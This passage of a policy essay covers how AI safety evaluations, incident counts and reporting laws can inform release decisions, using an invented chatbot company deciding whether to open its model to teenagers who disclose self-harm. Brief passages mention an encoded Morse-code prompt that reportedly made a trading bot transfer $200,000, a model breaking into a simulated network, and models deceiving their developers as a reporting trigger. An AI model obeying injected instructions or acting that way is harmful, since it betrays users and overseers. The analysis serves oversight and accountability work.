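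Collecting some evidence that has no pass mark also helps. In Zhang and Esposito's study, reviewers filled in a detailed checklist for each interview and also rated their overall impression out of ten. In early summer, the average impression of a version still in testing fell from 8.5 to 3.9, while the checklist scores barely moved. The reviewers had noticed something that the checklist did not cover. If the company had set a pass mark for the overall impression, people would have had a reason to game that too, so this approach works only while the impression remains informal.

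### When the company moves the threshold

The opposite worry is that thresholds put too little pressure on a company, because whoever wrote them can change them. GovAI writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company now says it can't commit to following those recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument is serious, but any developer could make it at any threshold.

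Thresholds can also change in less dramatic ways. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company removed persuasion from the framework to handle it through other policies. Google DeepMind can respond to an alert by changing the alert threshold if it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework just as its models approached or reached the "Critical" thresholds.

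Some of these changes may be improvements. Axios noted that most of OpenAI's document dated back to 2023, when nobody had seen a model like Astra, and three years of experience would probably have suggested some corrections. Outsiders can't tell from the new wording whether a company was correcting a threshold or making it easier to meet, but the date of the change can help. Anthropic's changelog shows that it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons on 26 May, about three months before the system card for Mythos 5.1. That makes it less likely that the company adjusted the threshold to suit that model, though outsiders still don't know when the first results came in.

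A company can reduce suspicion by applying a new threshold only to later models, or by reporting the current model's result under both the old and new thresholds. It can also require people who aren't responsible for the launch to approve the change. At Anthropic, the board has to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, but the board is itself part of the company. Legal duties to publish a threshold don't by themselves prevent anyone from changing it.

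These remedies also do little to stop a company from reinterpreting a definition without changing its wording. A company that wanted to avoid a "Critical" rating could decide that an undefended simulated network isn't a "hardened target", and nothing would appear in its changelog. The best protection is to publish the definition with a few examples of results that would count, such as breaking into a network like Zero Energy without help. A determined company could still explain away the examples, but it would have to do so publicly.

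The head of product adds to her rule that any change to the 10% limit applies only from the next version of the model. If the clinicians find 13 inadequate conversations in 200 and a colleague suggests that 12% was always the more sensible limit, she can consider 12% for the next version, but for this launch the clinicians still read another 400 conversations.

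## Counting incidents so that the count can guide action

If the head of product opens the model to teenagers, she will start to receive evidence that no test could have given her, such as complaints from parents and perhaps a call from a journalist. A monthly total of these cases is an unreliable sign of whether the product is becoming less safe, because the total can double when safety hasn't changed or stay flat while the product gets worse.

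### From an event to a tally

A harmful event adds to an incident count only if somebody notices it, connects it with an AI system and reports it. An editor or a program then decides whether the report meets the database's inclusion rule, and whether it describes a new incident or one already on record. A change at any of these steps can raise or lower the count, even if the number of harmful events stays the same.

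People can take months to notice and report an incident. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found an average reporting delay of 170 days for incidents involving automated vehicles, which mostly happen in public. A harmful private chat may go unreported for much longer, until a parent finds the log. The latest months on any chart of incidents will therefore tend to look safer than they were.

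Whether anyone reports an event depends on who has a reason to. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, Sean McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, argues that companies understand their own failures best but are reluctant to write them down, because people suing them could obtain the records. He says this is partly why companies have not shared incidents as he once hoped. Public databases instead rely heavily on journalists and on what editors have time to look for. This year Daniel Atherton, who edits the database, saw reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and searched back through the local press for earlier cases. His *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists 148 records added between May and July, at least 15 of them about Kosovo. He warns that such clusters don't measure how often harm occurred.

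The same event can count as an incident under one set of inclusion rules but not under another. When the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's models had broken into Zero Energy, its simulated network, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* grouped the test with real attacks on Canadian government services and labelled the group an incident. The AI Incident Database's rules ordinarily exclude failures that stay inside testing.

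The unit of counting matters too, because each incident adds one to the total however many people it affects. One of Atherton's 148 records concerns more than 8,000 users whom Discord's moderation system reportedly banned by mistake. Another concerns a Florida couple whom scammers asked to pay a vet's bill, using an AI-generated picture of their missing puppy. Time cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was at one point producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour, which an editor could enter as a single incident.

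The choice of unit can greatly change a trend. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. When they used a language model to estimate how many conversations each record covered, the totals were two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. One of the 2025 records drew on an OpenAI statement about user numbers, which presumably accounts for much of the jump. Three others described safety tests, which may not have involved any vulnerable users.

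### Where the published totals come from

| Source | What it includes | Recent figure | What can move the figure while safety stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Specific events in which AI helped cause alleged harm or near harm | 148 records added in May–July 2026 | Editors' time and interests |
| OECD monitor | News events that language models classify as incidents or hazards | About 19,533 by early December 2026 | News coverage; how the software groups articles |
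| Stanford AI Index | The AI Incident Database's records, by year | 362 for 2025 | Later additions to past years |
| Developers' misuse reports | Misuse that a company detects on its own service | No common total | Spending on detection; changes in criteria |

The AI Incident Database has the strictest published rule for counting incidents. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The guide normally excludes forecasts, service outages and wrong answers that nobody relied on. A later lawsuit about the same event becomes another report on the existing record. By January, the staff had annotated more than 5,000 reports by hand on what McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, calls a tight budget, so more funding could by itself raise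 next year's total.

The OECD's automated monitor includes much more, and it also counts hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. Recent hazards include a former OpenAI researcher's warning about a collapse in asset prices and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. According to the OECD, the monitor's total was about 17,629 in mid-September, up by about 1,900 in 11 weeks. Some of that growth may be repetition. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* warns that the software will probably treat articles published more than four days after an event as a separate event. A trial that stays in the news for months could therefore be counted several times.

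Stanford HAI's annual totals and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) both use records from the AI Incident Database. The MIT tracker adds categories such as severity and has supplied trends to Time. A reader who sees the same increase in all three places therefore has only one piece of evidence for it. Stanford HAI also warns that totals for past years keep changing, so anyone quoting one should give the date they looked it up.

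The database's total rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025, but in a survey reported in the same *AI Index*, the share of organisations that reported any AI incident stayed at 8%. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey doesn't give the true rate either, because it left out China and relied on business leaders' own accounts, but it does measure incidents as a share of organisations, while the database's total has no denominator.

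The OECD uses a different denominator, all AI news, and states that incidents have fallen as a share of it. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a talk about the monitor, described the share as stable. Either finding is a useful check on the impression that AI news is increasingly about harm, but doesn't show whether AI is becoming safer to use, because the number of articles about AI can grow much faster or slower than the number of people using it.

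*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, notes that the incident counts developers report rise when a company invests in detection, and that they include harms the company prevented. A company that stopped looking would report fewer incidents even if its systems were no safer. Counts are also hard to compare between companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company that files with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. But OpenAI also has a very large number of users, and incident databases overrepresent large companies in the English-speaking world.

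### Turning a count into a rate

Mengesha and colleagues recommend defining the question before counting. Their template covers who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The invented developer could ask how many of the conversations in which users aged 13 to 17 disclose self-harm receive an inadequate reply each quarter.

Suppose the company opens the model to teenagers in stages. Users, parents and staff report 40 inadequate conversations in the first quarter and 80 in the second, while disclosures triple. Clinicians also read a random sample of all disclosures each quarter.

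| | First quarter | Second quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 40 | 80 | Doubled |
| Disclosures | 2,000 | 6,000 | Tripled |
| Reported incidents per 1,000 disclosures | 20 | 13.3 | Down a third |
| Share of the clinicians' sample found inadequate | 8% | 8% | None |
| Estimated inadequate conversations | 160 | 480 | Tripled |
| Estimated share that anyone reported | 25% | 17% | Down a third |

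The clinicians' sample suggests that the model behaved the same in both quarters and that people reported a smaller share of its failures in the second. Early users may have been keener to complain, or the complaint button may have moved. Without the sample, a reader could conclude that the model had become more dangerous by looking only at the first row, or safer by dividing the first row by the second.

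Without such a sample, an analyst can still calculate how far the share of failures reported would have to fall to overturn the conclusion. Here the reported rate fell by a third, so the true rate rose if that share fell by more than a third. It is also better to give a range than to treat the reports as complete. If between half and nine tenths of incidents go unreported, 80 reports imply 160 to 800 incidents. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends more formal bounds of this kind, which widen as the unreported share grows.

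Severe incidents need their own row. If the model gave a method of self-harm in two of the first 40 reported incidents and 12 of the next 80, the rate of these cases rose from 1 to 2 per 1,000 disclosures even though the overall reported rate fell. Fourteen cases are too few to rule out chance, but reviewers should read all 14 without waiting for better statistics.

Near misses are the hardest to count consistently. The AI Incident Database requires that something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a bank clerk who stops a victim from paying a scammer. A built-in safeguard that works as designed usually doesn't qualify. That is sensible for a public archive, but the invented company should also log every dangerous reply that its filter catches before a teenager sees it. If the filter caught 50 last month and 500 this month, either many more dangerous replies are reaching the filter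 or the filter has become better at catching them. An engineer can tell which by running last month's filter on this month's conversations.

Mengesha and colleagues link the trends to actions. If both exposure and harm per use are rising, they call the trend "escalating" and recommend an urgent response. If exposure is rising but harm per use is falling, they call it "mitigating" and recommend continued monitoring. If exposure is falling but harm per use is rising, they recommend protecting the people still affected. If both are falling, new measures may be unnecessary. They don't classify the trend when the plausible range for either quantity spans more than a factor of 100. More publishers of incident charts should consider doing the same.

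They argue that trends are safer than absolute totals because a stable bias largely cancels out. This is right, but the bias in the table wasn't stable. An analyst who had only the counts of reported incidents and disclosures would have called that trend "mitigating" and inferred that the safeguards were working, even though the number of teenagers receiving bad replies had tripled.

### Miles and conversations

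Aviation is the usual example of how incident reporting should work. It has a mature confidential system for reporting near misses. According to the AI Incident Database, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because the industry keeps examining its own failures. Counting deaths without dividing by miles flown would understate the improvement, because people now fly much more.

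Automated vehicles are a closer comparison. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report collisions to the state, which also publishes the number of miles they drive. Abraham and colleagues could therefore check media-based records against mandatory ones. The AI Incident Database recorded 75 automated-vehicle incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, drawn from 565 reports. In 57% of the months, it recorded none. The researchers concluded that statistical models run on such records couldn't determine the state of the risk without experts to interpret them.

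The same team also studied fraud using deepfakes, for which nobody records anything comparable to miles. They instead used the number of people who had bookmarked eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and gave older bookmarks less weight. This is ingenious, but bookmarking a program is very different from attempting fraud.

A chatbot company has better data than that because it can count conversations, but conversations vary far more than miles do. If a company attracts millions of new users who want recipes, its self-harm incidents per million conversations will fall without any change in how it treats distressed teenagers. The denominator therefore has to be disclosures, which the company can only estimate, using a classifier and human checks, as the estimates of exposure showed. Harm is also harder to detect than a collision, which leaves a damaged car at a known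 place and time. A teenager may hurt herself days after a bad reply and never mention the chatbot to anyone.

### Software flaws in 2026

Software security had a similar problem this year on a much larger scale. The French technology site Clubic reported in November 2026 that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded by mid-month, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the surge to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

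Although the share held steady, the number of flaws that attackers use rose from fewer than 700 the year before to about 1,400, or 1.4% of 100,000. The share may still rise, because attackers have had little time to use flaws recorded in the autumn.

The people who catalogue and repair flaws need the total number found, because each flaw takes work whether or not anybody exploits it. A hospital's security team deciding what to fix tonight needs to know which of the exploited flaws are in software the hospital runs. Neither figure is enough for a minister who wants to know whether software has become less safe. AI can find flaws that have been in a program for years, so a record number in one year may partly reflect better searching.

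McGregor thinks governments should start by collecting reports of AI security incidents, such as hacked agents, because they already have experience sharing security reports and companies have less to fear from liability. This is politically shrewd, but a government that collected only these reports would learn very little about other incidents, such as those involving teenagers and chatbots.

### What companies must report by law

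Mandatory reporting could reduce the dependence on journalists, but the present laws cover little. The table shows the main triggers.

| Scheme | Who reports | What triggers a report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems; providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
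| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control |

Mengesha and colleagues argue that the EU's definition leaves out many harms that most people would call serious, and that the American laws are narrower still. A dangerous reply to one teenager would probably not trigger a report in California, even if she was badly hurt, because the law's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least a billion dollars of damage. The same reply might trigger a report in the EU if it led to serious harm and the company's model was in a covered category.

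European incident reports could be informative about single cases. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes a draft of the EU's code of practice, which asked companies for the chain of events and a root cause analysis. An official who receives such a report can investigate the company. But Mengesha and colleagues note that the reports go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. Individual events also trigger the reports, so even a complete collection would lack the denominator needed to calculate an incident rate.

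The public has little incident data to examine so far. The California and New York laws don't require the authorities to disclose individual reports. SB 53 requires California's emergency-services office to produce an anonymised summary each year, but only from 2027. McGregor wrote in June that the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute such data at scale did not yet exist. A bill introduced in Congress that month, H.R. 9333, would define kinds of incident and create a path to federal reporting.

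If California's first summary lists three incidents, legislators will want to know whether the count is low because the models are safe or because the definition is narrow. The office could help by also publishing how many companies the law covers and how many reports it rejected.

### When a raw count is enough

Some uses of incidents don't need a rate, because one case is enough to show that something can happen. In May, someone reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens. A developer whose agents handle money should test for encoded instructions straight away, without first estimating how many bots there are.

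Developers can also learn from single incidents, provided that somebody investigates them properly. The AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers* page includes a case in which the parents of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon allege that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thinking and failed to intervene when he expressed intent. The allegation is unproven, but the invented developer can still check how its own model responds when a teenager expresses suicidal intent, and whether the response gets worse in a long, personal conversation. A public summary is enough to suggest that test, but investigators usually need the company's logs to find out what went wrong inside the original system.

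Counts also help hold companies and governments to account. Atherton's work on Kosovo preserved local cases that foreign media had mostly ignored, which was worthwhile even though it distorted the quarterly total. Families and legislators may reasonably care about the number of deaths, whatever the rate per million conversations.

Others may mistake a count or a striking case for a measurement of risk. Earlier this year, a post on the AI Incident Database's blog stated that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Abraham and colleagues describe how, four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that a "study" had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale. Public databases should keep publishing their totals, but each total should appear with the rule for including incidents and a warning that the total is not a rate.

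### What to count after the launch

To decide whether teenagers should keep their access, the head of product needs to know the share of disclosures that receive an inadequate reply, estimated from a random sample. The clinicians read 400 disclosures a quarter, which takes about 100 hours at 15 minutes each. They draw most of the 400 from conversations that the classifier flags and some from the rest, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

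She keeps her limit of 10%. With a simple random sample, 53 or more inadequate conversations out of 400 would put the whole 95% interval above the limit, and the company would suspend teenagers' access until engineers had repaired the model. The weighting will change that threshold somewhat, so the team calculates the exact number before the first quarter. If the interval includes 10%, access continues under the session cap while engineers work on the failures and the clinicians read more conversations. A sample of this size can't reliably detect a change of two or three percentage points between quarters, so she shouldn't take a fall from 8% to 6% as proof that the model has improved.

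Under a separate rule, each severe case triggers a review, whatever the incident rate. If the model gives a teenager a method of self-harm, or someone reports that a teenager was hurt after a conversation, a clinician and an engineer read the conversation within a day, and either can suspend the feature involved. The company shouldn't wait for a quarterly rate, because one conversation may reveal a fault that affects hundreds of others.

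Neither rule uses the number of complaints. Staff still read every complaint, partly because a parent may describe a failure that the clinicians' form has no box for. They also check how many of the inadequate conversations in the sample led to a complaint. If only two out of 32 did, the company has a good reason to make complaining easier, even though that will raise its incident count.

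## Writing the requirement into lab reports and public rules

The head of product at the invented company now has a limit, a test and rules for what to do after the launch, but they are all in the company's internal files. If its system card reports only that the model refused 98% of self-harm requests, parents and regulators can't tell what she decided or why, which the company could explain in about a page.

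### An entry for each decision

A goal-first entry in a system card would state the decision, the information needed to make it, the measure, the evidence that the measure is valid, the decision rule set in advance, the result with its uncertainty, the action taken and what would reverse that action. The invented company has already written most of this down.

Suppose the clinicians found 13 of the first 200 conversations inadequate, read another 400 as the rule required, and found 27 more. The table shows the resulting entry next to the refusal rate alone.

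| Part | Bare refusal rate | Goal-first entry |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Not stated | Whether to open the repaired model to users aged 13 to 17 with a session cap, or delay. The head of product decides |
| Information need | Not stated | How often the model mishandles conversations in which teenagers disclose self-harm |
| Measure | Refusals of 1,000 single messages written as if by adults, graded by a language model | Share of test conversations that a clinician judges inadequate, because a reply is dangerous or no reply offers suitable help |
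| Validity evidence | Not stated | Youth workers checked the range of disclosures. Two clinicians agreed on 57 of 60 conversations. Nobody has yet compared the results with real teenagers' conversations |
| Decision rule set in advance | Not stated | The limit is 10%. Open at 11 or fewer in 200, delay at 30 or more. Otherwise read 400 more, and open only if the 95% interval for all 600 is below the limit |
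| Result | 98%, up from 96% | 40 of 600, or 6.7% (95% interval 5% to 9%) |
| Action | Not stated | Opened with the session cap. Nobody overrode the rule |
| What would reverse it | Not stated | About 53 inadequate conversations in a quarterly sample of 400 real disclosures would suspend access |

Readers can now argue with the company that 10% is too high, or that a simulated 14-year-old is a poor substitute for a real one. They can also question the evidence. Agreement on 57 of 60 conversations is weaker evidence than it seems, because two clinicians who each rejected one conversation in 15 at random would still agree on 52 or 53. The company should therefore add how many conversations each clinician rejected.

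The entry also makes the company look worse. A company that reported "mishandles one in 15 conversations with distressed teenagers" would seem less safe than a competitor that published only "refuses 98% of self-harm requests." This is the best argument for a shared template or a legal rule, because no company wants to be the only one to publish its failures in this form.

A company needs one entry for each decision, however many tests it ran. The old refusal rate can stay in the system card under a separate heading for monitoring.

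### STREAM and Evaluation Cards

Two existing templates already contain most of these parts. STREAM, the standard for chemical and biological tests that Reed and colleagues applied to three reports from 2025, calls for reports to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. It also includes the falsification item that none of the three reports met.

Two of its less prominent items are worth copying into any system card. One is how long the company allowed for interpreting the results before deployment. Results that arrived the evening before a launch probably had little influence on it. The other is whether anyone notably disagreed about what the results meant. Readers would want to know, for example, if the invented company's lawyers and clinician interpreted the same 40 failures very differently.

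STREAM is weaker on the decision itself. Under STREAM, a report should give a conclusion about the model's capabilities or level of risk, but it need not identify who used that conclusion or what they did next. A report could satisfy every item and still not show whether a worse result would have delayed the release. STREAM also covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, so the invented company would have to adapt it.

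*Evaluation Cards* proposes a reporting checklist that would fill this gap. The checklist, which draws on a review of 52 papers, covers the link between results and actions, as well as which uses of the results people should avoid. It would have helped to include "Do not use this figure to judge the model's safety for minors" beside the 98%.

The working version of the tool is more limited. It gathers published results automatically and has fields for a benchmark's goal, audience, limitations and out-of-scope uses, but no field for a decision. Its designers left out the choices that evaluators make during testing and rarely publish, because they thought another form would discourage people. They were probably right, but the tool can't show whether a developer connected a result with a decision until developers start publishing that connection.

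### What the survey of 5,816 models found missing

The designers used the tool to survey about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, as of June 2026. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one setting that another evaluator would need to rerun the test, which is much more basic information than a decision rule. For most tests, the designers checked for only two settings, the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

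Developers reported fewer of these settings than outside evaluators did. The survey found 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark with reported results from both. The developers' records contained none of the settings, and the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

For 98.2% of all model-metric pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually had nothing to compare a score with. Where several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, their results differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. On one general-knowledge benchmark, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and the evaluation group Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. A buyer shouldn't rely on either figure before finding out why they differ. Some differences may come from errors in the survey's software, which identified benchmarks correctly in only 77.4%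 of a checked sample.

The survey found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the tool looks for, or about three of 28 items. This low figure mainly reflects missing summary cards. The tool draws much of its documentation from these cards, which another program generates from papers and data repositories, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a card scored 93% and the rest scored 11%. The creators of many benchmarks without a card may have documented their work well elsewhere.

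The field for a link to a plan registered in advance was empty throughout, which is the most relevant gap for tracing figures back to decisions. The survey has no count of how many results came with a decision rule, because the tool has nowhere to record one.

### Official guidance

Official guidance now tells evaluators to start with a purpose, but it offers much less help with acting on the result. In January 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) explains that evaluators should document what they want to measure and how they will use the results. They should also say whether a benchmark measures the thing directly or is only a proxy.

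This would have helped the hypothetical team, because it would have had to write that it was using single messages from adults in place of conversations with teenagers. But an evaluator could still describe the intended use as "to inform the release decision" without saying what result would have stopped the release.

In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton ask for reliability thresholds to inform decisions about deploying AI. They compare this to aviation, where systems must meet specific reliability targets, based on the consequences of failure, before they enter service. They note that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable when a person checks its work but inadequate when it works alone. The same score could be high enough for one decision and too low for another, which is a good reason to set the threshold for the decision rather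 than for the test. The researchers were also promoting their own framework for measuring reliability, but this argument doesn't depend on it.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), an August draft numbered AI 200-2, is closer to a goal-first method. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) An organisation begins with its own objectives and builds an assessment to suit them, rather than following a standard list of tests. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, describes the four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". In the last stage, the organisation interprets the results for use in its decisions. A drawback of this flexibility is that a company could choose objectives that its existing tests already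 meet.

In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) also puts purpose first and asks evaluators to refer to that purpose in their reports. However, the guidance does not cover the interpretation of results, refusal testing, or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it applies to neither the invented team's refusal rate nor the clinicians' test that replaced it. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), this was the network's first best-practice document, and the network says that later ones may cover the excluded areas.

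As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have published a final version of either draft. NAAIMES was still citing the initial draft of AI 800-2 in July, and comments on AI 200-2 closed only on 6 October. On 24 November, NIST requested comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it.

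The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. But Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date. Outsiders could not tell whether companies were volunteering for a demanding test or a trivial one.

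### Rules in the EU, California and New York

Binding and partly binding rules require more of developers, but a developer could comply with all three main rules and still publish a metric that informs no decision.

| Rule | What it asks of developers | How an uninformative metric could comply |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice | Set measurable tiers of risk, run valid and reproducible tests, and justify going ahead | A sound test whose result the company already knows |
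| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that describes capability thresholds; publish summaries of risk assessments | A vague threshold, with scores that nobody compared with it |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Publish and follow a similar framework | The same |

The EU's code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. As NAAIMES notes, an appendix to the code requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity roughly means that a result doesn't come from a flaw in the test.

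These are good requirements, but a test can meet all of them and still have no bearing on a choice.

Other parts of the code come much closer to a goal-first entry. A company that signs the code may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by criteria it has already set out. In its report to the EU's AI Office, the company must justify that judgement, describe how it decided to proceed, and state the foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold. This last requirement is very similar to asking what would reverse the decision.

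An official who reads this report can therefore trace a figure to a decision, but the public may see only a summary. The code also focuses on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, so it probably would not cover the invented company's decision about teenagers.

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, and how they review those assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. The law lets each developer set its own thresholds and doesn't require them to be testable. A company could write that its leadership "considers a range of benchmark results", then publish a summary of the scores.

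California's law may even encourage vagueness, because a developer that breaks its own published framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company that promises to delay at 30 failures in 200 takes on a legal risk that it could mostly avoid by promising only to consider the results carefully. Legislators could reduce this problem by treating a signed and published override as compliance. New York's RAISE Act, which has not yet taken effect, probably has the same weakness because legislators brought it close to California's law.

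Neither law is about ordinary conversations with teenagers, but another Californian law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots. As passed in 2025, it requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. This metric is readily available because a company can count referrals from its logs. A rise could mean that more users were in distress, that the company had become better at noticing them, or that the chatbot had started giving a helpline number to users with minor complaints. Officials would learn much more if operators also reported how many users disclosed suicidal thoughts and what share of them got adequate help, as judged by clinicians reading a sample of the conversations.

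A modest addition to any of these rules would close much of the gap. For each result a company cites to support a release, the company would have to name the decision and give a plausible result that would have changed that decision, or else label the figure as information only. Regulators wouldn't need to choose the metric or the limit, which they would probably do badly in a field where a hard test can saturate within months.

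### The case for compute thresholds

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the best example of an available metric that belongs in law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ to define a frontier model.

Anyone who knows a language model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate the figure:

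training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), on about 15.6 trillion tokens (the fragments of words it learns from). Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's.

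A law that requires safety tests has to specify which developers it covers before any test results exist. Training compute is useful for this because a developer can work it out before training begins, and an inspector can check it roughly against hardware records. A compute threshold also exempts small companies. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute as a first filter for identifying models worth a closer look, but argues that it shouldn't by itself determine which safeguards they need.

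Compute thresholds also do well on the five audit questions. They are used to decide which legal duties apply, crossing a threshold changes that decision, the duties are specific, and a dated public document sets all of this out. A metric can therefore be both available and relevant to a decision.

The objection to compute thresholds is that compute is a loose proxy for risk and is getting looser. Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better training methods are one reason. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, performance that took 10²⁶ operations to reach would take only 10²⁵ after about 27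 months (8 × log₂ 10), so a fixed threshold would miss models as capable as those it used to catch.

Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, or let a model use more compute on each task after training. And compute doesn't measure exposure. A small chatbot with 50 million teenage users could do more harm than a much larger model that 200 chemists use under supervision.

These objections rule out using compute to judge whether a model is safe, but they are much weaker against using it to decide which developers must investigate. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer does some unnecessary paperwork. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is more serious, so a law needs a way to catch exceptions. In the EU, the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk after considering other evidence, including its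 number of users. Developers above the threshold can also argue that their model doesn't pose systemic risk. California relies on a state department to recommend changes to its definitions each year, which is slower and can't deal with a single worrying model.

The invented team's old refusal test can play a similar part inside the company, by showing which new versions need a closer look.

### Confidentiality, burden and box-ticking

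Most of a goal-first entry is safe to publish, because a limit of 10% gives nothing away to a competitor or an attacker. Companies will object that these entries reveal too much, and they have a stronger case for test questions and the methods testers used to get around safeguards, which are more sensitive, particularly in biology. STREAM sensibly counts an item as met when a company leaves out such details for security reasons, provided that a third party attests to them. SB 53 also lets companies redact sensitive material if they explain why, and requires them to keep the original for five years.

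Lawsuits are a harder problem, as they are for incident records. If a teenager is hurt after a bad reply, the family's lawyers could use the entry to show that the company knew about a 6.7% failure rate and launched anyway. The company could answer that it had compared the rate with those of other chatbots and set its limit beforehand, but its lawyers might still prefer to have nothing in writing. That would leave the head of product with worse records for her next decision.

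*Evaluation Cards* notes that developers have not widely adopted this kind of documentation, partly because new forms duplicate work they have already done for system cards. But for the invented company's entry, the paperwork looks like a small burden compared with gathering the evidence. Reading 600 conversations at 15 minutes each takes 150 hours, and writing a page about them takes perhaps two. A developer that can't afford the test can publish a shorter entry that says so, which would still be more useful to parents than the 98% figure.

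An entry also doesn't need a rigid threshold. A company that prefers to weigh several tests together could publish the kind of indicative results Reed and colleagues asked for, such as two or three combinations that would have changed its decision.

The objection most likely to prove correct is that the requirement will become box-ticking. Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, writes from experience that organisations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. *Evaluation Cards* raises a related worry that developers will present complete documentation as evidence of a good evaluation. It avoids giving grades for this reason, but admits that it can't fully prevent the misreading.

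A goal-first entry could fail in the same way. A company could set its limit at 60% of conversations being inadequate, find that 7% are, and announce that it had followed a rule set in advance. Adding the staff's forecasts to the entry would make this easier to spot. If they had all expected fewer than 10%, a limit of 60% was never going to delay anything. Regulators could also read a few entries closely each year instead of checking that every company had filled in every part.

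### What embedded assessors could check

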